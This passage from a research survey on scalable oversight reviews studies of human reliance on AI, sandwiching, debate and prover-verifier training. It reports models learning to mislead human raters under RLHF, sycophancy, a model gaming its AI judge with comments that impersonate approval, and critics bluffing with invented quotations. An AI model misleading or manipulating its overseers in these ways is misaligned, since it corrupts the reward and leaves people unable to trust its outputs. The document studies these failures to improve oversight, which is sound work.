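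Outcome grading can also give similar scores to people with very different skill. In Fok and Weld's image-classification example, a person who was 80% accurate alone reached 82% with a poor AI whose answers were easy to check. Someone who was 50% accurate alone would reach 55% in the same way. Both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance.

Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means accepting the AI's advice when one should expect it to be better than one's own judgment. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person is right 60% of the time, the person should accept the AI's answer when unsure. Accepting it is still appropriate even if the answer turns out to be wrong.

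How much a person can expect to gain from working with an AI depends on what they know about it. Someone who knows only its past accuracy will always follow either the AI or their own judgment, whichever is more accurate overall, so they can't do better than the more accurate of the two. A photographer who knows that a camera's automatic exposure often fails in snow can override it there and leave it on elsewhere. Someone who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms can accept its alarms and look more closely when it reports nothing.

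In the example with 100 questions, suppose the overseer discovers that the AI is right on only 50% of the questions about one branch of law, while the overseer is still right on 60% of them. If six of the 100 questions are about that branch, answering those six themselves gets the overseer 6 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.6 more right answers, on average, than always deferring. But the overseer first has to learn where the AI is weak.

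### Too much trust, or trust in the wrong places?

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. It defines a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, interprets it perfectly and picks whichever answer has the higher expected payoff.

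Their calculation uses four scores. R₀, the baseline, is what someone would get by always following either the person or the AI, whichever is better. R, the benchmark, is the ideal decision-maker's score. B is the real person's score. Rₘ is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person does. Then

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

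Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

The overseer and the 95% AI disagree on 41 questions. If those questions contain enough clues to show who is right each time, the benchmark is 98 and the baseline is 95. The table gives the losses in questions, before dividing by the difference of three:

| Overseer | Follows the AI | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
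|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses correctly | 38 of 41 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defers | 41 of 41 | 95 | 3 | 0 |
| Keeps six of their own answers, three of them right | 35 of 41 | 95 | 3 | 0 |
| Keeps three of their own answers at random | 38 of 41 | 92.4 | 0 | 5.6 |

The overseer in the last row follows the AI exactly as often as the perfect overseer but gets the worst score. This overseer can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject, and advice to trust it more or to trust it less wouldn't address that problem.

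Guo and colleagues analyzed the law-exam questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment and found that people had relied on the AI somewhat too much, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from misjudging which recommendations to accept. In Lai and Tan's older experiment on hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would barely have beaten it. No change to the interface could have produced much complementarity, and a superhuman model would leave even less room for it.

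Payoffs also let the measure weight some mistakes more heavily than others, which Schemmer's ratios don't do. But Guo and colleagues still calculate the benchmark from the right answers.

### When nobody can grade the answer

A researcher who doesn't know the right answers can see only that the overseer and the AI disagreed on 41 questions and how often the overseer switched to the AI's answer. The perfect overseer and the one who chose at random would look the same, since both switched 38 times.

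*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on over-reliance has mostly studied fields with clear standards, such as medicine and programming. Over-reliance is harder to detect when people ask a model about a life choice or an ethical question. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how people seeking personal and moral advice choose between AI advisers whose decisions and values match their own to different degrees. Researchers can study these choices without knowing the right answers, but an adviser's agreement with a person's values is not evidence that its forecasts are right.

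Unreliable answers can be worse than none, and overseers can't always tell which answers are unreliable. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* distinguishes "crisp" tasks, on which experts can agree whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define a bus. The paper focuses on fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a test of a model's honesty implies about its behaviour in use. Even experts can agree on a wrong answer for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it.

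Errors in expert labels could distort a measure of reliance. Suppose a researcher uses expert labels that are right 90% of the time to grade an AI that is right 99% of the time. If each question has two options and errors are independent, the experts and the AI disagree on 108 of every 1,000 questions. The researcher records 108 AI errors, but the experts are the ones who are wrong on 99 of them. An overseer who is right 60% of the time, again independently, will initially agree with the experts on about 45 of the 108, and these are the questions that count towards relative self-reliance. The AI is right on about 40 of those 45, so the overseer gets a better score by rejecting right answers.

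### Learning when to trust, and when to stop checking

A developer may know the right answers without telling the overseer. A rater who never finds out which verdicts were wrong cannot use those errors to learn a model's weaknesses. In *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with 100 people that links appropriate reliance to what people learn while working with an AI. Berger and colleagues found that few experiments on human-AI pairs told participants the answers as they went along.

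Raters learn less from feedback as errors become rarer. If a model makes a particular kind of mistake once in every 1,000 answers, a rater who gets full feedback on 500 answers has about a 61% chance of never seeing it. Developers could collect mistakes and show them to raters together, but only mistakes that someone has already identified.

Strategy-graded reliance doesn't require the overseer to find the model's weaknesses if someone else can provide a reliable estimate of its accuracy. But under this standard, an overseer who is right 60% of the time and knows only that the model is right 99% of the time should accept all of the model's answers. Fok and Weld say it is arguably naive to think a person provides meaningful oversight when explanations merely induce blind trust, and ask whether a superhuman AI should work alone.

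Always deferring to the model may be sensible for someone who just needs an answer. But a rater who always agrees with the model tells the developer nothing new about it, and the 99% accuracy figure can go out of date. If the developer retrains the model and its accuracy falls to 80% on some subject, raters who always defer will approve the new mistakes too.

So strategy-graded reliance is the better rule for deciding whose answer to use, but it is incomplete as a rule for oversight, because someone has to keep producing the evidence the strategy depends on, even when their own judgments are less accurate than the model's.

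### What a sandwiching result supports

Sandwiching provides that evidence for tasks that experts can grade. A good result shows that the non-experts tested, with the help they were given, could judge a particular model on questions whose answers experts knew. Developers want to conclude that experts with the same help could judge a model that exceeds them on questions nobody can grade. This assumes that the gap between experts and a superhuman model resembles the gap between non-experts and today's models.

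The non-experts' success would be more convincing if they reached the right verdicts for the right reasons. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight experiments check only whether the verdict was right. A judge might reject a faulty proof because one sentence sounds odd, without noticing the step that fails. If judges reject 80 of 100 faulty proofs but can identify the fault in only 50 of those 80, the other 30 correct rejections may depend on cues that a better model wouldn't leave.

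*FindTheFlaws* provides five datasets for testing this, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. For most of the faulty solutions, experts marked where the error was or described it. Researchers can therefore score both a judge's verdict and whether the judge found the same error as the expert. One subset contains arguments that reach the right verdict on a computer program but give the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues tested AI models on the datasets, not people. They used another model to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same error, so their scores may include that model's mistakes.

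Researchers could also use these records to find out why an oversight method does worse on harder questions. In debate, judges might find the arguments harder to follow, or debaters might win more often with bad arguments. Accuracy could fall by the same amount in both cases, but training on the judges' verdicts would reward dishonesty only in the second.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* also recommends testing non-experts on questions that experts find easy to judge, and using finished research projects whose results appeared after the model's training data ends. Using finished projects makes the tests more like real research, but projects with clear results may be easier to judge than the ones for which developers most need help.

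Neither approach covers mistakes that human experts wouldn't think to look for. The paper describes a hypothetical AI agent that writes a test for scheming and puts the word "scheming" in the file's name, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not check for it.

### Chess and Go as test cases

Researchers can judge chess moves without relying on human experts, because chess engines are far stronger than any person and computers have worked out the result under perfect play for positions with seven or fewer pieces. A researcher could ask club players to choose a move and show them advice from several engine-backed advisers, some of them set up to recommend losing moves with plausible reasons.

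A chess experiment would avoid several problems with existing experiments. A computer could grade thousands of positions, so researchers wouldn't have to estimate relative self-reliance from three cases. They could recruit everyone from beginners to grandmasters and measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They could withhold feedback from some players, since raters also work without it. They could also select bad advice for how often players accept it, which ordinary studies of automation bias don't do.

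The engine can be wrong. In 2022, researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and this revealed that KataGo could misjudge whether a large encircling group of stones was safe. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, then used the same weakness to beat a top program in 14 of 15 games. A system can therefore be better than any person on average and still make errors that people can exploit once they know about them. A researcher who used such a program to grade advice would have marked its mistakes in these positions as correct play.

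Chess is also unusually well suited to oversight. An adviser can support a recommendation with a sequence of moves, which the player can test by trying other replies. The city deciding on a congestion charge has no comparable way to check advice, and its decision also depends on what residents value. A method that fails in chess would therefore be a poor candidate for questions whose answers are harder to grade, unless it failed because chess demands so much calculation. Success in chess would be weaker evidence that the method works elsewhere.

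### Counting harm instead of mistakes

Accuracy gives the overseer of a very good model little to do, but developers may care more about rare, serious errors. Suppose accepting a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as holding back a right one. The overseer should then hold an answer back whenever

chance it is wrong × 20 > chance it is right × 1

which means whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the overseer should hold back every answer unless something makes it look safer than average. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the overseer should accept answers by default, but hold back any with a warning sign that is at least five times as common among wrong answers as among right ones.

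This is still strategy-graded reliance, but the best strategy is no longer to defer every time. The overseer only has to recognise warning signs, which is easier than knowing the right answer. However, someone has to establish that the signs are more common among wrong answers, which again requires a set of answers already known to be right or wrong. The developer also has to decide how much worse one mistake is than another, and people may disagree about that even when they agree on the facts.

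### Trusting a tested procedure

A doctor relies on a laboratory's blood test without repeating it, and the laboratory regularly runs the same test on samples whose contents it knows. The overseer of a superhuman model could similarly rely on a procedure for approving answers, which might combine AI critics, automatic checks and human judges. People would then spend their time testing how often the procedure lets known errors through, rather than judging individual answers they can't evaluate.

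If a procedure catches all of 300 known errors, a developer can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of errors like those. To show that it misses fewer than 0.1%, it would have to catch all of about 3,000. These figures apply only if the model's future errors resemble the test errors, and the developer has to judge whether they do.

That judgment is especially difficult in safety research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to decide whether the next model is scheming. People and agents would combine many findings into an overall safety assessment. The assessment can be far too confident if the findings share an assumption, even when each finding is sound within its stated uncertainty.

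Suppose a developer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming. Ten papers then report results that are each twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is still a 10% chance that the theory is false and the papers are uninformative. The chance of scheming is then

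0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 0.1% ≈ 5%

which is about 50 times higher. Reviewers who checked each paper separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a wrong conclusion. Physicists gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the error, and the first reliable evidence of that error could be the catastrophe that the assessment was meant to prevent.

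## What happens when a model is trained against its overseer's judgment?

A developer can rely on a tested checking procedure only while the model's new errors resemble those in the test. An autopilot roughly meets that condition, because its faults don't become more common where a pilot forgets to look. A model trained on human approval may not meet it, because an error that the overseer accepts earns the same reward as a correct answer.

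Some interface research studies opponents who adapt in this way. In phishing, criminals send messages that imitate a bank or an employer to steal passwords. They drop the messages that people recognise and keep sending the ones that work. Manipulative design, also known as dark patterns, steers people into choices they didn't mean to make, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. A company can show different customers two versions of a page and keep whichever gets more of them to agree, which is close to what RLHF does with answers. Unlike phishing victims, who usually discover the theft, a rater who approves a hidden error may never find out.

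### How selection changes the errors that remain

Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are correct, 18% contain errors that are easy to see and 2% contain errors that are hard to see. Raters pass 95% of the correct answers, 10% of the visible errors and 90% of the hidden ones. Each round of training then makes a type of answer more or less common according to how often it passed:

new share = old share × pass rate / average pass rate

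The average pass rate in the first round is 79.6%, so the share of correct answers rises to 0.80 × 0.95/0.796, or 95.5%. Two rounds give:

| | Correct | Visible errors | Hidden errors | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80.0% | 18.0% | 2.0% | 18% |
| After one round | 95.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |
| After two rounds | 97.6% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 82% |

The raters' false-pass rate has risen from 18% to 82% because training removed nearly all the errors they were good at catching. They have not become careless, since they still pass the same proportion of each type of error. A developer who kept testing them on the original model's errors would still measure 18%.

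In this example, training has cut errors from 20% of answers to 2.4%, and the share of approved answers that are wrong from 4.5% to 2.1%. But the raters now give little protection against the errors that remain.

Hidden errors became slightly more common in the first round, because the visible errors had left a gap for every other type of answer to fill. After that they declined. Compared with correct answers, they lose ground in every round:

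hidden errors / correct answers after n rounds = (2/80) × (0.90/0.95)ⁿ

Hidden errors therefore keep increasing only if raters pass them more often than they pass correct answers. If raters passed 98% of hidden errors, the ratio of hidden errors to correct answers would grow by about 3% a round, and hidden errors would make up about 11% of answers after 50 rounds and 36% after 100.

RLHF's usual objective works similarly. It rewards high scores and penalizes drift from a reference model, with β setting the strength of the penalty. Its exact solution multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the reward. If r is the logarithm of the pass rate, setting β to ½ gives the same result as two rounds of selection, and a lower β corresponds to more rounds. Real training can differ from this solution because a model can also learn kinds of answers it almost never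 gave before.

### When people prefer the wrong answer

People can approve an error more often than the truth if it tells them what they want to hear. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users at the expense of accuracy. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. People and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one. Researchers at Anthropic say that frontier models are known to exploit reward models' biases, and that this is one cause of sycophancy.

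Suppose 70% of users with a mistaken belief approve of an answer that corrects them, and 85% approve of one that agrees with them. If 5% of the model's answers to these users agree with the mistake at first, about 27% will after ten rounds of selection for approval, and about 72% after twenty.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it, because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

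Before OpenAI released the new model, its automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The trial was poor protection because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, namely whether users liked the answers.

### An experiment on misleading raters

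Users who rate a chatbot's answers to their own questions may be easy to flatter, but paid raters mostly judge answers to other people's questions and have instructions to follow. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could unintentionally teach a model to mislead such paid raters.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story from QuALITY and argued for its choice. The 35 raters could consult the story but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run it on their own test cases.

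Wen and colleagues trained the models on stand-ins for human approval. For reading, they used one reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY stories and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset, because students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests. Raters then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

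| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False-pass rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, story arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. False passes rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 percentage points for programming, though the paper's summary writes these figures as percentages. In relative terms, false passes became about 60% more common in both tasks. In the first row, raters choosing between two answers ended up less accurate than chance.

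The evaluators put in at least as much effort after training, but the answers they were judging had changed. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing.

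After training, the programming model's wrong programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of these tests, whereas the original model's typically failed the first one. In one example, only the trained model's program passed every test the student had written, even though it passed just 26.8% of the dataset's tests for that problem and the original model's program passed 58.3%.

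As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward based on whether their answers were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

### What the models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found a serious problem with the reading task. During training, the program cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (pieces of words), although the stories average about 5,000. They estimate that the shortened story didn't contain enough information to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received none of the story.

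The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not determine whether its answers were correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, each of their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then used a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full story, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

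The results don't quite support the paper's summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. With the newer model and new prompts, cutting the stories again left accuracy close to chance but did not bring back the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. The change of model or prompts must also have mattered, which makes the original result look fragile.

Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward and did not repeat the study with human raters. For programming, they found that training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense code that students found hard to read. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information by design, because real raters can't check everything either.

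That reply is somewhat persuasive, since the overseer of a superhuman model will also lack information, but the model should have that information. Wen and colleagues hid most of the story from the model and all of it from the reward model, while Chandna and colleagues either showed both the whole story or restored the original cuts. Neither team tested the case that matters most for scalable oversight, in which the model knows the right answer and the overseer can't recognise it.

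Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising a model for human feedback gives it an incentive to mislead, and that commercial systems trained on user feedback have already done so. They only doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training with paid raters.

### How persuasive can a model be?

How far a model can learn to exploit its overseer also depends on how persuasive it can become. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several frontier models with human persuaders in four experiments. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a person who argued for it. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

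| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The improvement after coaching was small enough to be due to chance.

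The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

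Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). A rater in the same position would reward a model for making more claims, whether or not they were true.

In the fourth experiment, an AI and canvassers from a fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3p compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. The effects on political attitudes faded over the following five to ten months, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI and from 7.3 to 0.4 for human persuaders. This fading does little to protect oversight, because a rater usually gives a verdict within minutes and the developer trains on it.

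Participants in these experiments gave opinions on policy, and nobody asked them to look for errors. Raters who have evidence to consult and are paid to be accurate may be harder to persuade. The researchers also told the models to persuade by providing information, and did not train them on these participants' reactions. Hackenburg and colleagues nevertheless warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion to influence the people who audit it.

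### Rewarding answers that a weaker model can check

One way to counter this is to reward a model for solutions that are easy to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used a prover-verifier game to try this on school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A stronger model, the prover, wrote solutions and earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

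The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became easier for people to check in a limited time. Training a model only to get the right answer had made its solutions harder to follow. However, the helpful prover was less accurate than it could have been if it hadn't had to convince the verifier.

People also became worse at catching mistakes in the sneaky solutions as training went on. Unlike the verifier, they had not learned from those solutions in each round. A developer would therefore have to keep the sneaky version away from users and keep retraining the verifier as the prover improves.

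The method needs an answer key to reward the two roles and train the verifier. It might still help with harder problems if the habit of writing checkable solutions carries over. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that prover-verifier games aim at legible reasoning rather than true conclusions.

### Training a critic alongside the model

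Debate can train a model without an answer key by using the judge's verdict as the reward. In an early experiment, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a Llama model to debate copies of itself about QuALITY stories (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). One of the researchers reports in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the judge, also a trained model, became more accurate as the debaters grew stronger. No other protocol they tried showed a significant gain of this kind.

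In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate stops the model in training from exploiting the judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge provides the reward. The judge here was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and it stayed fixed throughout. They trained a version of the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems.

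In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, a second copy of the model also wrote a critique of up to 150 words, depending on the experiment, before the judge decided. The judge gave eight independent verdicts, so if six favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training in both roles updated the same underlying model. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a comparison where they rewarded the model directly for being right.

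| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

The two-point gain is small, and the difference after the peak matters more. With the judge alone, reward kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the truth. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held up. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is valuable even if the peak is hardly higher.

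The baseline model gamed the judge mainly by writing comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic, as if someone had already approved the work. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A human rater would probably notice such a crude trick, so this form of judge hacking may be weak evidence of how a model would exploit people.

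### Critics that win by bluffing

Debate did not remove judge hacking. In early trials without a word limit, the critic's output grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. Their word limit solved this problem but may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI also lost its advantage over people when it had to write less.

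When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations and falsely claim that the solver had misread the question. The judge often accepted these falsehoods. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy close to what a single critique had achieved with the stronger judge. But the solver's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

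In the selection model, a critic helps by lowering the pass rate of hidden errors. If critiques cut that rate from 90% to 50% and changed nothing else, hidden errors would fall to 0.7% of answers after two rounds, and the false-pass rate on the remaining errors would be 39% instead of 82%. But if the critic's bluffs also cut the pass rate of correct answers to 50%, the ratio of hidden errors to correct answers would stop falling, so the critic has to be more convincing when it is right than when it is wrong.

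Kenton and colleagues found it hard to train a critic to convince a fixed judge of the truth. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when they used the answer key to train it as a judge, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the fixed judge. They suspect that the fixed judge was too hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too noisy.

In a mild test of misalignment, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at a similar level to before, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This is encouraging, but training may not override a model's own goal as readily as an instruction in a prompt.

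Kenton and colleagues describe a similar but less successful experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which debate training raised the solver's accuracy but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve and judge most of the problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning.

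All of these experiments used AI judges. A person can't give eight independent verdicts on every solution in a long training run, so a developer would probably use an AI judge too, perhaps one trained to imitate people. Kenton and colleagues argue that using an older model to judge a newer one realistically reflects future development. But their judge and solver had similar designs and training, and a human judge might be vulnerable to quite different tricks. Mathematics also has definite answers, and the researchers expect plausible falsehoods to be harder to reject in subjects without them.

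### When a critic improves the reward

Elasky and colleagues studied the reward without training a model on it. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker one judged whether it was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution alone. This open form of consultancy is a tougher comparison for debate than the form used in most debate experiments, where the consultant is assigned an answer to defend. In debate, a critic could also agree or disagree with the proposer.

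They measured the judge with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying correct solutions and for identifying wrong ones. They also read transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
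| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. Where debate helped, it cut false passes by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the rate of wrongly rejected solutions about the same. Cutting false passes is more useful for training than cutting wrong rejections, because passing a wrong answer trains the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

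In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is the better classifier and the judge treats its objections as claims to verify. They identified both conditions after seeing the results, and with only five pairings they can't separate the conditions from each other or from the models' general ability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post updated in June 2026, they added mathematics problems and described the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

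Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Further replies changed few verdicts, which suggests that a developer could save money by asking for one independent critique. But the critics in this experiment were not rewarded for winning. Kenton and colleagues did reward their critics, which learned to bluff when the judge was weak, and the solver's reply then became useful.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions before using debate to produce rewards. A developer can find out whether judges check a critic's objections by reading what the judges write or watching what they look up, even on questions that nobody can answer. To test whether the critic is a better classifier than the judge, the developer needs questions with known answers. The developer also has to update the result as training continues, because the errors that the critic must find will change.

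## Can an oversight protocol tolerate human error?

Debate needs someone to give a verdict, and people get some verdicts wrong. Researchers who study debate mathematically have looked for rules under which a limited number of human errors does no harm. Their proofs rely on assumptions about people, and interface researchers could test several of these assumptions.

### One small question at the end of a long argument

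Debate theory treats the person as an oracle, a computer science term for a device that answers questions without revealing how it works. The debaters keep splitting a question that is too large for the person into smaller ones until they disagree about something the person can answer.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. A second model claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step, which uses a library of existing code. The first model cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the program runs a different version of the library, so the person overseeing them only has to look up the version number.

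In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little of such an argument a judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a computation. Her opponent, Bob, points to a step that doesn't follow, and the judge checks only that step. If there are a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits (0s and 1s) to find the step Bob means, and three more for its result and two inputs. Doubling the number of steps adds one bit.

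The calculation assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misjudges a step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would be as efficient, and how many questions about human values they would require.

Because people check so little, each check is also very important. Suppose people would wrongly see a fault in one of every 10,000 correct steps. A flawless argument of a million steps then contains about 100 steps that Bob could dishonestly challenge and win, and he needs only one. Interface researchers could estimate this error rate by showing people single steps out of context, including correct steps that look wrong.

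### Why repetition removes only random error

People don't all give the same answer, so some versions of the theory have the oracle return each possible answer with some probability. Errors are random if the right answer is the most likely one, and systematic if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. As with ratings, collecting more answers corrects random errors but not systematic ones.

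A debate protocol from 2024 handles random error by repetition. When one debater disputes the other's estimate, the judge averages many independent samples of the disputed step. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), the proof requires at least 20 million answers to the same question if that step is a human judgment. Theorists choose such numbers to make a proof work, so a real protocol might need far fewer.

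### Letting the challenger overwrite some answers

In 2025, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to handle systematic errors. They assume that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε, and that nobody knows which questions these are. The debate then has an extra rule:

1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it isn't.
2. Bob chooses a set of questions on which he will reject the human answer. The set can cover at most a fraction ε of all questions.
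3. Whenever the debate reaches a question in his set, Bob replaces the person's answer with any answer he likes.
4. The judge decides the debate as if Bob's answers had come from the person.

Suppose Alice defends a false statement with an argument that relies on people's mistakes. People are wrong on at most a fraction ε of all questions, so Bob can defeat her argument by putting all those questions in his set and correcting the answers. But Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold if any fraction ε of the answers were wrong. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, she can win exactly when such an argument exists. Hilton and Irving are less sure what happens when the debaters' abilities are limited.

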